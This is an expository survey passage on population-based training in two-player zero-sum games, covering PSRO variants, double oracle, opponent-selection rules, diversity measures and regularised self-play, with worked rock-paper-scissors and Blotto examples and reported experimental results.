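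Liu and colleagues showed that the distinction can be large in practice. They trained populations on a game in which each agent picks a point on a plane with several hills. The exploitability of the population's own equilibrium mixture was 0.41 when agents were rewarded for behaving differently from earlier ones, and 0.13 when they were not. But when each population used its best mixture against the strongest test opponents, the scores were nearly equal, at −0.126 with the reward and −0.125 without it. The rewarded population contained the agents needed for a safer mixture, but the equilibrium computed from its own payoff table did not include them.

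Population exploitability is much harder to compute than effective diversity. It requires a best response from the whole game, as a single agent's exploitability does, so the evaluation matrix is not enough.

### Why a larger gamescape may not help

Yao and colleagues prove that enlarging the gamescape is neither sufficient nor necessary for lowering population exploitability. Their main example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player can also choose strong rock, strong paper or strong scissors, each of which beats its ordinary version. The opponent has only the ordinary options.

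The first player's population contains ordinary scissors, strong rock and strong paper. The opponent's population contains rock, paper and an equal mixture of the two, but not yet scissors. The first player can add one of the two candidates shown in the last two rows.

| First player's agent | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors (not yet seen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |
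| Strong rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Strong paper | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Candidate 1: strong scissors | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Candidate 2: half rock, half strong rock | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |

Strong scissors scores exactly the same as ordinary scissors against the opponents seen so far, so it adds nothing to the gamescape. The half-and-half candidate enlarges the gamescape because no mixture of the existing agents can match its results. A method that maximizes the size of the gamescape would therefore select the half-and-half candidate.

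But strong rock does at least as well as the half-and-half candidate against every opponent, so adding the candidate is useless. Before either candidate is added, the first player can guarantee an average of 0.2 by playing 40 percent scissors, 40 percent strong rock and 20 percent strong paper. Adding the half-and-half candidate leaves that guarantee unchanged, while adding strong scissors raises it to 0.33. Population exploitability, which in this asymmetric game averages the two players' shortfalls, stays at 0.40 with the half-and-half candidate and falls to 0.33 with strong scissors.

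Yao and colleagues give a second example in a symmetric game, so the problem also arises when players have the same options. They add that a reward for unusual results can encourage an agent to lose on purpose. The half-and-half candidate is outside the gamescape partly because it loses every game against paper.

The theorem is consistent with the 2019 guarantee that a population with more mixtures never does worse. That guarantee concerns the agents themselves, and therefore their results against every possible opponent, whereas Yao and colleagues' examples concern results against only the available opponents. These examples illustrate the gap that Balduzzi and colleagues had described between the empirical and the functional gamescape, and show that it can lead a training method to choose the wrong agent.

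### The policy hull

Yao and colleagues solve this by describing agents by what they do instead of how they score. The policy hull of a population is the set of all mixtures of its agents, with each mixture treated as a way of playing. Strong scissors and ordinary scissors then count as different, whoever the opponent is. A population whose policy hull contains another's has the same or lower population exploitability.

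Their training method, PSD-PSRO, adds this idea to the best-response step of the PSRO loop. It looks for an agent that maximises

(payoff against the opponent's mixture) + λ × (distance from the policy hull),

where λ sets the importance of novelty. The distance is the gap between the new agent and the most similar mixture of existing agents. To measure it, the method compares the probabilities that the two assign to each move, averaged over the situations that arise in play. Finding the most similar mixture exactly is expensive, so in practice the team samples mixtures and uses the closest one. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary PSRO.

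With exact optimisation, the method stops enlarging the policy hull only when the population contains an equilibrium. In experiments, it reached lower population exploitability than at least three earlier methods on six-card Leduc poker and on a table of results between 888 StarCraft agents. In the card game Goofspiel, its final agents won an average of 62 percent of games against the final agents of three rival methods. The exploitability results are stronger evidence, because every fixed strategy in Goofspiel has a simple counter and a win rate depends on the opponents.

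A larger policy hull still does not ensure a stronger population. In the strong-scissors example, the half-and-half candidate is a new way of playing, so it enlarges both the policy hull and the gamescape, but population exploitability stays at 0.40. Adding ordinary rock would be just as useless, since strong rock is never worse than ordinary rock. If distance is the sum of squared differences in probability, ordinary rock is as far from the policy hull as strong scissors. The novelty term is then the same for both, so the choice between them depends on the payoff term.

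Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead select for population exploitability directly in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*. Their method trains several candidates, estimates the population exploitability that would result from adding each one, and keeps the candidate with the lowest estimate, along with the opponent it trained to make that estimate. With the same number of games, it came closer to equilibrium than earlier PSRO variants. This suggests that novelty is a substitute that takes less compute, and that measuring population exploitability is better when enough compute is available.

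### Other measures of diversity

*Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), compares six diversity measures and lists five as attempts to enlarge the gamescape. Only Yao and colleagues' measure targets the policy hull. Liu and colleagues distinguish response diversity, which compares results, from behavioural diversity, which compares play.

Liu and colleagues measure response diversity by the distance from a new agent's row of results to the existing gamescape. For behavioural diversity, they compare how often different situations and moves occur when the new agent plays. They argue for using both measures because a tiny change in behaviour can completely change the result, as when one wrong turn in a maze leads to a dead end. *Conflux-PSRO* (2024) considers both strength and behaviour when it builds one agent out of several. It shortlists agents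 with high equilibrium probability, then chooses those that play differently from one another.

Perez Nieves and colleagues use a determinantal point process, a random way of picking subsets that makes similar items unlikely to appear together. Their measure, expected cardinality, is the average size of a subset picked from the population, where the similarity of two agents depends on their rows in the matrix of results, A. It equals Σ λₖ/(1 + λₖ), where λₖ are the eigenvalues of AAᵀ, and it can never exceed the rank of A. By rank alone, two nearly identical agents count as fully distinct. For example, an agent that plays rock 99 percent of the time and scissors otherwise barely differs from one that plays rock 98 percent of the time, and adding the second to the first hardly raises expected cardinality.

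The two measures can give conflicting results even for small populations. When there is more than one equilibrium, the table uses the one that spreads probability most evenly.

| Population | Effective diversity | Expected cardinality |
|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors, stakes 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, stakes 1 | 0.33 | 1.50 |
| Stakes 1, with a second scissors | 0.33 | 1.67 |
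| Stakes 1, with an agent that ties with everyone | 0.19 | 1.50 |
| Stakes 1, with an agent that beats the other three by 0.4 | 0 | 2.15 |

Adding a second copy of scissors to a population of rock, paper and scissors increases its expected cardinality. The duplicate doesn't change effective diversity, but adding an agent that always ties lowers it, because that agent receives a quarter of the equilibrium probability. Both additions are redundant and leave the gamescape unchanged, so neither measure is as insensitive to redundant agents as the gamescape is.

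### Finding an equilibrium or learning the whole game

Yao and colleagues judge diversity by whether it helps find an equilibrium. Balduzzi and colleagues regard finding an equilibrium as necessary but not sufficient. They want a population with "a complete understanding of the strategic dimensions of the game", which could play safely against a strong opponent and take full advantage of a weak one.

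They argued that any game can be changed so that finding an equilibrium is trivial. Suppose a complicated game gains an option that always forces a tie. A population containing only that option has zero population exploitability, so by that measure there is nothing left to learn. But all the original strategies and counter-strategies still exist, and a player who knew them could beat opponents who make mistakes. The agent at the centre of the disc game is in the same position, since it ties with every opponent.

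This reply justifies considering more than population exploitability, but it doesn't make the empirical gamescape a good guide. In the strong-scissors example, the candidate that enlarged the gamescape was no better than an existing agent against any opponent, so it wouldn't help even a player who wanted to exploit mistakes, whereas strong scissors did add to the player's knowledge of the game.

The choice of goal also affects how long a curriculum can last. If the goal is zero population exploitability, training is finished once the population contains an equilibrium, which in the disc game can happen with three agents. If the goal is to exploit every kind of opponent as fully as possible, those three agents may still have much room to improve, since they could win by larger margins if they moved outwards. But training a best response to their equilibrium mixture provides no signal to move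 outwards, because no agent beats the mixture. Balduzzi and colleagues designed rectified Nash response to continue training past that point. It trains each equilibrium agent against the opponents it already beats or ties.

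## Choosing which opponents to train against

Rectified Nash response is one of several rules for deciding whom an agent should train against. The rules share a training loop and differ mainly in the probability they give each agent in the population. With some rules, the loop provably reaches an equilibrium eventually, but with rectified Nash response it can fail to, even in a game with only four strategies.

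### Double oracle

The loop derives from an algorithm for a robot playing laser tag. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, considered a robot that has to cross a building while an opponent watches through sensors. The robot cannot detect the sensors, so it has to choose its path in advance. Its penalty grows with the distance it travels, and grows faster wherever a sensor sees it. This is a zero-sum game whose table has a row for every path and a column for every sensor placement, and there are far too many paths to write it out.

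But once the opponent's mixture of placements is fixed, an ordinary route-planning program can find the best path quickly. The double oracle algorithm uses this program as the robot's oracle and a search through the placements as the opponent's.

1. Start with one arbitrary path and one arbitrary placement.
2. Solve the small game that contains only the paths and placements found so far. This gives an equilibrium mixture for each side.
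3. Search all possible paths for the best response to the opponent's mixture, and all possible placements for the best response to the robot's.
4. Add both responses to the small game and return to step 2. Stop if neither is new.

The best responses also bound the value of the game, measured as the robot's expected loss. The robot's best path against the opponent's current mixture gives a lower bound, because the opponent can guarantee at least that loss by keeping to the mixture. The worst placement for the robot's current mixture gives an upper bound, because the robot can guarantee no greater loss by keeping to its own. A user can stop as soon as the gap between the bounds is small enough. When neither side finds anything new, the bounds are equal and the mixtures are an equilibrium of the whole game.

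On a map of 135 by 113 cells with 92 possible sensor placements, double oracle finished in 18 seconds after 30 rounds. Solving the full problem directly took almost two and a half hours, partly because the computer ran short of memory.

In a finite game, the algorithm must converge because it eventually runs out of new strategies to add. It may have to add every strategy in the game first, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. McMahan and colleagues expected that most strategies would never be needed in practice, since a robot has no use for paths that go in loops.

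That expectation can fail badly. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) constructs games in which each player has an equilibrium strategy that mixes only two options, yet double oracle can need at least 2^(k−1) rounds, where k is proportional to the number of states in the game. For k = 30, that is more than 500 million rounds. This worst case assumes an unlucky start and unlucky choices among multiple equilibria or best responses, so it is little evidence of how double oracle performs in typical games.

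### From double oracle to PSRO

PSRO, the loop from *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, replaces the paths with neural networks and the route planner with reinforcement learning. For each training game, the program draws one opponent from the chosen mixture. The new agent plays the whole game against that opponent, and only the new agent learns from the result.

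Balduzzi and colleagues use a slightly different oracle. It starts from an existing agent and returns a version that scores better against the mixture by at least a small amount ε, if it can find one. The rules compare as follows with this oracle.

| Rule | Opponents | What the program trains | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | The latest agent only | The latest agent | One agent, which replaces the old one |
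| Uniform response | Every agent, with equal probability | The latest agent | One agent |
| Nash response | The equilibrium mixture of the population | The latest agent | One agent |
| Rectified Nash response | For each equilibrium agent, the equilibrium opponents that it beats or ties | Every equilibrium agent | One agent for each equilibrium agent |

Uniform response is a version of fictitious play, a procedure from 1951. It gives every agent equal weight, however good the agent is, which can make it slow. Suppose the population is rock and paper. Against an equal mixture of the two, paper scores 0.5 on average and scissors scores 0, so the best response is another copy of paper. With two papers and one rock, paper and scissors both score 1/3. Scissors becomes the only best response once there are three papers. Nash response gives rock no weight once the population includes paper, so the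 next agent it adds is scissors.

Lanctot and colleagues pointed out that Nash response trains an agent only against equilibrium strategies, so the agent gets no practice in parts of the game that those strategies never reach. A poker agent, for example, might never see the bets that only weak players make. The team compromised by giving every agent some minimum probability of being chosen as an opponent, however poor its results.

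In a transitive game, the equilibrium puts all its weight on the best agent, so Nash response is the same as self-play. In other games, Nash response has an advantage over self-play because any agent that beats the equilibrium mixture must enlarge the gamescape. The equilibrium mixture does not lose to any agent in the population, so it does not lose to any mixture of those agents either. An agent that beats it must therefore be one that no mixture of the population could imitate.

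### Why Nash response stops in the disc game

This guarantee is useful only while there is an agent that beats the mixture. In the disc game there may soon be none.

The earlier self-play path began at (1, 0) and turned clockwise by about 5.7 degrees at each step. Among agents 0 to 31, the later agent wins every match. The equilibrium therefore puts all its weight on the latest agent, and Nash response with the same step size produces the same agents as self-play. The two methods diverge when agent 32 joins and the population surrounds the centre for the first time.

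In the disc game, the payoff is linear in the opponent's coordinates, so a mixture of agents gets the same results as a single agent at the mixture's average position. If that position is not at the centre, some agents in the disc beat the mixture. Once the population surrounds the centre, it includes at least one of those agents, so the mixture cannot be an equilibrium. The average position of every equilibrium must therefore be the centre. One such mixture plays agent 0 about 53 percent of the time, agent 32 about 45 percent and agent 16 about 2 percent.

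An agent at the centre ties with everyone, so no response to it does better than any other and the gradient is zero. Nash response therefore stops with 33 agents, whereas self-play would keep moving around the disc. The population now contains an equilibrium, but it may still be able to improve by beating predictable opponents by larger margins.

(How much room remains depends on the oracle. An exact best response in the disc game is always on the edge of the disc, where the margins are largest. The early stop therefore matters most for agents that improve in small steps, as neural networks usually do.)

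### Training on strengths and training on weaknesses

Rectified Nash response restarts training by leaving out some opponents. As an example, suppose rock is at (1, 0), scissors is 120 degrees anticlockwise from it, and paper is another 120 degrees on. Each agent beats the next one anticlockwise by 0.87.

Training against an opponent pushes an agent in the direction of the opponent's position rotated 90 degrees clockwise. For rock, the push from scissors points 30 degrees away from straight outwards, the push from paper points 150 degrees away, or mostly inwards, and the push from a copy of rock points sideways. These pushes are equally strong and their directions are equally spaced, so they cancel, and training rock against an equal mixture of the three doesn't change it.

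Now suppose rock trains only against scissors, which it beats. A gradient step of size 0.1 takes it from (1, 0) to about (1.09, 0.05), further from the centre. If paper and scissors also train against the opponents they beat, the triangle expands and each win is worth 1.02 instead of 0.87. (Including the copy of rock, with which it ties, changes the angle but not the outward part of the push.)

If rock trains only against paper, which beats it, the same step takes it to about (0.91, 0.05). When all three agents train only against the one that beats them, they form a smaller triangle, and each win is worth only 0.72. Balduzzi and colleagues explain that training rock against paper makes it more like scissors. In this example, the new rock lies exactly on the line from the old rock to scissors. A population that kept its old agents would gain nothing from the new rock, because it could already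 imitate it by mixing the old rock and scissors.

The advice to ignore weaknesses makes sense for a population whose owner can choose among the agents, because another agent can compensate for each weakness. This assumes the population already includes agents that can do so. The same advice would be odd for an agent trained to play alone.

### The Blotto and Lotto experiments

The team tested the four rules on two games in which almost every way of playing has a counter. In Colonel Blotto, which researchers often use to model electoral competition, two players secretly divide their coins among several areas. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and the player who wins more areas wins the game. The experiment used three areas and ten coins per player, which allows 66 divisions.

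Cycles are easy to find. The division (4, 3, 3) beats (6, 2, 2), which beats (5, 5, 0), which beats (4, 3, 3). Every division can be beaten, because an opponent can give up the area where the player put the most coins and outbid the player in the other two.

Differentiable Lotto is a smooth game, so agents can be trained by gradient ascent. The experiments used nine customers placed at random in a square. Each agent chooses positions for several servers and divides one unit of mass among them. Each customer is divided among both agents' servers, with nearer servers getting larger shares. An agent's score is the total of its servers' shares, weighted by their mass, minus the same total for its opponent. The game fixes the average distance of an agent's servers from their centre at one, to keep the agent from placing them all in the same spot.

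The team ran 1,000 games of Blotto and 500 of Lotto. They allowed every method the same number of oracle calls and compared the resulting populations by relative population performance. Matching oracle calls is fairer to the other methods than matching rounds, because rectified Nash response can make many calls in one round. The call count excludes the computation needed to play the agents against one another, which the team considered small for populations of this size.

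Rectified Nash response beat the other three methods in both games over a wide range of budgets. Nash response and uniform response performed about equally well, and self-play came last. In Lotto, all the methods increased the area of the gamescape, but only rectified Nash response did so in every round. (As the example of the duplicate scissors showed, a larger area is weak evidence of progress.)

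The comparison put self-play at a disadvantage, however, because self-play outputs one agent and the other methods output a population. In Blotto, its final agent therefore had to face opponents that could draw on many agents. When the team let self-play keep all the agents it had produced, it still came last in Lotto, but by a smaller margin. In Blotto it slightly outperformed both Nash response and uniform response, which the team called surprising but did not explain.

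A likely reason is that self-play in Blotto keeps moving from one division of the coins to another, which leaves behind a varied collection of agents. Relative population performance is then calculated using the best mixture of those agents. If so, self-play's disadvantage in Blotto came mostly from discarding its old agents, and much less from its choice of training opponents. A method's low place in the other rankings could likewise be due to the agents it discarded.

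These experiments compare the methods with one another. They do not measure how much an ideal opponent could win against any of the populations, and rectified Nash response had problems on that measure.

### The strategy that rectified Nash response misses

McAleer, Fox and colleagues proved in *Pipeline PSRO* (2020) that rectified Nash response can stop without finding an equilibrium, even with an exact oracle. Their example is the previous section's game, in which a fourth strategy beats each of rock, paper and scissors by 2/5.

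| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | −2/5 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2/5 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2/5 |
| Fourth | 2/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 0 |

The game's only equilibrium is to play the fourth strategy every time. Suppose the population starts with rock. Paper joins next, then scissors, because each wins 1 when it joins, while the fourth strategy would win only 2/5. The equilibrium of these three is an equal mixture.

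The rule now trains each of the three agents against the opponents that it beats or ties. Rock therefore trains against rock and scissors. Against an equal mixture of the two, rock scores 1/2 and the fourth strategy scores 2/5, so the best response is rock itself. By symmetry, paper and scissors are also the best responses to the opponents they train against. Training therefore ends without adding the fourth strategy, to which the population loses 2/5 per game.

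This proof follows the description in the 2019 paper's main text, where the current agent's results determine the opponents before training starts. The paper's pseudocode, read literally, keeps all the equilibrium opponents and sets the losses of the agent being trained to zero, so which opponents affect training can change as the agent changes. The paper's proof that the rule maximises effective diversity uses the pseudocode's version.

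The two versions give different answers in McAleer and colleagues' game, as you can see by giving each of the three opponents weight 1/3 and adding up the payoffs. In the row for fixed opponents, the agent being trained is rock, so only the games against rock and scissors count. The last two columns show the fourth strategy with winning margins of 2/5 and 3/10.

| Training objective | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Fourth (2/5) | Fourth (3/10) |
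|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed opponents | 1/3 | 0 | −1/3 | 4/15 | 1/5 |
| Losses count as zero | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/5 | 3/10 |
| Nash response | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/5 | 3/10 |

(McAleer and colleagues rescale the weights in the first row to add up to one, which turns 1/3 and 4/15 into 1/2 and 2/5.)

The literal pseudocode finds the fourth strategy only if its margin is above 1/3, and the version with fixed opponents only if it is above 1/2. Nash response finds it at any positive margin. With a margin of 2/5, this game is therefore a counterexample only to the version with fixed opponents. Reducing the margin to 3/10 repairs the proof, because the fourth strategy still beats every other strategy, but rock scores higher than it under both versions, so both miss it.

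Rectified Nash response gives more weight to large wins against a few opponents than to modest wins against everyone, so it left out the fourth strategy. This is a failure even if the rule was meant to enlarge the gamescape as well as find an equilibrium, because the fourth strategy beats the equilibrium mixture and adding it would have enlarged the gamescape.

Balduzzi and colleagues had themselves described a related failure. If every agent has a weakness that no other agent shares, rectified Nash response can keep adding specialists that each exploit one opponent and are useless against the rest. For example, under the literal pseudocode, a strategy that wins 2 against rock and loses 2 to both paper and scissors scores 2/3, twice as much as rock, paper or scissors. Against the full mixture, it loses an average of 2/3 per game. Such a population would keep producing new opponents but might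 never become harder to beat.

In experiments, McAleer and colleagues found that the rule rarely came close to an equilibrium in random symmetric games, including some with 60 strategies, and never reached low exploitability in Leduc poker. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* had earlier reported that it failed in Kuhn poker. Together with the proof, these results are good evidence against using the rule to find equilibria, but they leave open whether it is useful for building a varied population in a game like Blotto.

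### Pipeline PSRO

Ordinary PSRO has to finish training one agent before it can start the next, and in a large game each agent may have to relearn basic skills from the beginning. One attraction of rectified Nash response was that it trains several agents at once. Pipeline PSRO also trains agents in parallel, and it restores the guarantee of convergence that rectified Nash response lacks.

Deep Cognitive Hierarchies, an earlier parallel method from the same 2017 paper as PSRO, fixes a number of levels in advance and trains one agent at each level against a mixture of the agents below. All the levels train at the same time, without stopping. When an agent at a low level changes, the agents above it face different opponents and change in response, which alters the opponents of agents higher up. McAleer and colleagues found that this method almost never converged in random games unless they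 gradually reduced the learning rate, which can make training slow.

Pipeline PSRO trains several agents in parallel and freezes each one once it stops improving. Suppose agents 1 to 4 are frozen and three computers are training agents 5, 6 and 7. Agent 5 trains against the equilibrium mixture of agents 1 to 4, agent 6 against that of agents 1 to 5, and agent 7 against that of agents 1 to 6. When agent 5 stops improving, Pipeline PSRO freezes it and starts training agent 8 against the equilibrium mixture of agents 1 to 7. Agent 6 is now the lowest-numbered agent still in training, and all its opponents are frozen.

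Only the lowest agent can join the frozen population, and it finishes its training against a mixture that no longer changes. With an exact oracle, it is therefore a best response to the equilibrium of the frozen population, which is what double oracle would have added, so the proof for double oracle applies. The agents higher up affect only the speed of training. They train against opponents that are still changing, which gives them a head start when they become the lowest agent.

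In the random games, Pipeline PSRO approached an equilibrium in every experiment. In Leduc poker with three computers, it reached an exploitability of 0.4 almost twice as fast as a simpler method in which all the computers trained against the same mixture. The team also tested it on Barrage Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a game tree of roughly 10^50 positions. After 820,000 games, it beat four existing programs 71 percent of the time on average. But those programs could not beat even intermediate human players, and nobody can calculate exact exploitability in a game of that size. The Stratego result is therefore better evidence that the method can run on a large game than that it came close to an equilibrium.

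### What a better rule would need to know

The guarantee that Pipeline PSRO inherits does not limit how long training takes. This limitation applies to every rule that chooses a mixture using only results between agents in the population, including Nash response and uniform response. Zhang and colleagues proved that for any such rule, and for any number of strategies N, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with N strategies on which the rule either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. Someone designing a game to defeat the rule can work out in advance which mixture it will choose and make the best response to that mixture almost worthless.

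These games are not necessarily hard to solve. Zhang and colleagues also showed that if the equilibrium of such a game uses S strategies, a different rule can find it by adding at most S + 2 strategies. But that rule requires payoffs from the whole game, which nobody has for a large game.

They compared the practical rules on 13-card Goofspiel, giving each the same number of training steps. The figures estimate population exploitability, so lower is better.

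| Rule | After 19 million steps | After 154 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform response | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Nash response | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| Equilibrium-like mixture with a minimum probability for each agent | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Mixture that an opponent from the whole game could exploit least | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Choice among several trained candidates | 0.31 | 0.05 |

As in the 2019 experiments, Nash response and uniform response performed similarly. Lanctot and colleagues' compromise, which gives every agent a minimum probability, did worst. The large improvement came from the previous section's method of selecting directly for population exploitability, which trains several candidates and keeps the one that is best for the population. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same candidates but picked one at random, much of the advantage disappeared. So looking beyond the population's own results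 seems to matter more than the exact formula for mixing old opponents. Plain Nash response was just as good or slightly better in Kuhn poker, a game so small that a few agents soon represent it well.

Better formulas may still be possible. To search for them, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly rewrites a program with a language model and keeps the versions that score well on a test. They started from uniform response and scored each new rule by the exploitability it reached after 100 rounds on four small games. The best rule was complicated, so they removed parts of it and tested what remained.

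The simplified rule starts with equal weights. At each repetition, it takes each agent's result against the current mixture, subtracts the population's average result, and adds the difference to that agent's running total. Agents with positive totals get weight in proportion to them, and the others get none. After at least 1,000 repetitions, the rule outputs the average of all the mixtures. On games that AlphaEvolve had not used, the simplified rule did slightly better than the complicated original. Both rules ranked among the top three on all 18 games in the full test, which included Blotto with three areas and ten units.

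These scores depend on the final mixture as well as the training opponents, a problem Wang and colleagues had raised about such comparisons. Li and colleagues separated the two effects in one test. The complicated rule used one formula for training and another for the final mixture. When they used the final-mixture formula for training too and changed nothing else, exploitability typically became about 3.6 times as high. All these tests used exact best responses and games small enough to search completely, so they do not show whether the choice of opponents matters as much when a neural network has to learn each response.

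## Whether populations outperform plain self-play

An agent that trains only against itself in a cyclic game can keep cycling through the same strategies, but a small change to how it updates its strategy can make it settle down. In the largest comparison so far, population methods did no better than self-play with that change. This casts doubt on the assumption, shared by all the rules in the previous section, that a cyclic game requires a stock of old opponents.

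### Damping the cycle

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, studied an update they called magnetic mirror descent. Let π_t be the current mixed strategy, and let q_t(a) be the average result of option a against it. The next strategy is the π that maximises

Σ π(a)q_t(a) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_t).

The first term rewards options that do well, and the other two are penalties. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one strategy is from another: KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/ρ(a)). The first penalty pulls the strategy towards a reference strategy ρ, the "magnet", with strength α. The second limits how far the strategy moves in one update, and a larger η allows larger steps. If the magnet gives every option equal probability, the first penalty acts as an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability widely.

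The solution is

π_{t+1}(a) ∝ [π_t(a) · ρ(a)^{αη} · e^{ηq_t(a)}]^{1/(1+αη)}.

A rock-paper-scissors player starts with a mixture of 50 percent rock, 25 percent paper and 25 percent scissors. Against this mixture, paper earns 0.25 and scissors earns −0.25. With η = 0.5 and no pull (α = 0), one update multiplies paper's weight by e^0.125 and scissors' weight by e^−0.125, which gives 49.8, 28.2 and 22.0 percent after normalization. With a uniform magnet and α = 0.5, the update then raises each weight to the power 0.8 before normalizing, which flattens the mixture to 46.4, 29.5 and 24.1 percent. The table continues both calculations, with percentages rounded.

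| Updates | No pull: rock, paper, scissors | Exploitability | With pull: rock, paper, scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50, 25, 25 | 0.25 | 50, 25, 25 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 22, 55, 23 | 0.34 | 31, 37, 32 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 20, 19, 62 | 0.43 | 33, 33, 34 | 0.01 |
| 24 | 68, 15, 17 | 0.51 | 33, 33, 33 | 0.003 |

Without the pull, the strategy cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back, and ends up twice as exploitable as it began. Near the equal mixture, each update rotates the strategy about 16 degrees around that mixture and moves it 4 percent farther away. The pull divides the distance by 1.25, so the strategy still rotates but gets about 17 percent closer with each update.

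Sokota and colleagues proved that the method converges exponentially fast if η is at most α/L², where L is the largest payoff in the table. For rock-paper-scissors L is 1, so the example is just within the limit. Step size and pull have to be tuned together because a weaker pull can only damp smaller steps.

However, the point it converges to is usually not a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the players may use only rock and paper. The equilibrium is to play paper every time, but a uniform magnet keeps some probability on rock, namely 1/(1 + e^{1/α}). With α = 0.5 this is 12 percent, and an opponent who always plays paper wins 0.12 per game. With α = 0.2 it is 0.7 percent. Game theorists call the result a quantal response equilibrium, in which players make mistakes, but make costly ones less often. (Rock-paper-scissors hides the problem because its equilibrium happens to coincide with the magnet.)

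Researchers therefore weaken the pull during training, or let the magnet trail behind the current strategy. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) cites proofs that, with these changes, methods in this family reach a Nash equilibrium when they store strategies in tables, but *NashDreamer* (2026) reports no known proof for magnetic mirror descent itself. The table-based proofs do not cover neural networks, which change their play in many situations at once.

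### Seven algorithms on five games

Magnetic mirror descent is a policy gradient method, meaning that it shifts probability directly towards actions that turn out well. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard policy gradient method, also has an entropy bonus and a limit on the size of each update. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) suspected that PPO had performed poorly in earlier comparisons mainly because nobody had tuned it properly.

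To test this, they wrote software that computes exact exploitability for five games with hidden information. One is Liar's Dice, in which players bid on a set of dice but see only some of them. The other four are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex (a game about connecting opposite edges of a board) in which neither player sees the other's moves. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who tries to use an occupied cell loses the turn.

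| Game | Situations a player can distinguish | First player's result at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 15.7 million | 0.02 |
| Dark Hex, 3 by 3 | 6.1 million | 1.00 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3 by 3 | 27.3 million | 0.38 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 million | 0.67 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 million | 0.55 |

Leduc poker, the usual test game in this literature, has 936. (The five games favour the first player, so the team averaged each agent's results over both seats.)

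They compared three generic policy gradient methods (PPO, a variant called PPG, and magnetic mirror descent) with four specialised ones:

- NFSP, a neural version of fictitious play, trains against an average of its own past strategies.
- PSRO derives from double oracle.
- ESCHER derives from counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which records at every decision how much better each option would have done and then favours the options with the most regret.
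- R-NaD adds a pull towards a reference strategy to the rewards.

The team tested each method with 50 settings per game, running each setting three times for 10 million steps. They then ran the best five settings ten more times with new random seeds. The experiments totaled 7,000 runs and more than 345,000 hours of processor time.

None of the specialised methods outperformed the generic ones. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. PSRO did poorly in most games, though in Dark Hex some of its runs found an equilibrium. NFSP and R-NaD occasionally matched the policy gradient methods but usually fell short. Matches between the trained agents gave a similar ranking.

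PSRO's one partial success was in 3-by-3 Dark Hex, an unusual game because the first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins and so doesn't need a mixture. PSRO did poorly in the abrupt version, where the first player has no guaranteed win.

Tuning seems to explain much of PPO's bad reputation. The best average results came from entropy bonuses weighted between 0.05 and 0.2, but seven popular software libraries set the default between 0 and 0.01. With those defaults, PPO would have had almost no damping from the entropy bonus.

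The population methods may also be slow. Even with exact best responses and no neural networks, fictitious play still had an exploitability of 0.10 to 0.29 after 512 rounds on three of the games, while a version of CFR had reached about 0.001 or less. A neural population method must also train a new agent in every round.

### What the comparison leaves open

Rudolph and colleagues cautioned that they had not shown their hypothesis to be true. Four of the five games are closely related. The team tested only the original PSRO, using an older learning method (deep Q-learning) for its best responses, and none of its dozens of successors. Preliminary runs suggested that every method was still improving after 10 million steps. Two members of the team had also co-invented magnetic mirror descent. The team published all its tuning results because it had predicted the outcome.

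The larger limitation is that exploitability, the score used, doesn't measure the variety of strategies or the ability to exploit weak opponents, both of which Balduzzi and colleagues also wanted from a population. The comparison is good evidence that self-play doesn't need a population to avoid cycling, but it doesn't test whether self-play can replace a population as a source of different opponents.

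The games were also fairly easy to explore. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) points out that an agent in these benchmarks rarely needs a long series of correct actions to receive any reward.

### Self-play in larger games

Two later projects used regularised self-play in games far too large for anyone to compute exploitability exactly. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues trained a program called Ataraxos to play Stratego, a board game in which each player arranges 40 hidden pieces. It learned from 163 million games against itself, starting with large updates and strong regularisation and reducing both over time. If the regularisation weakened too quickly, the program improved fast at first, then lost its randomness, stopped learning and often became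 easy to exploit.

Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time Stratego world champion, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Training cost a few thousand dollars and used about a five-hundredth of the compute of DeepMind's earlier Stratego program. Niemeijer could adapt between games and Ataraxos could not, so the match is some evidence that Ataraxos has no obvious weaknesses. But one person playing 20 games is a much weaker test than an opponent trained specifically to beat the program.

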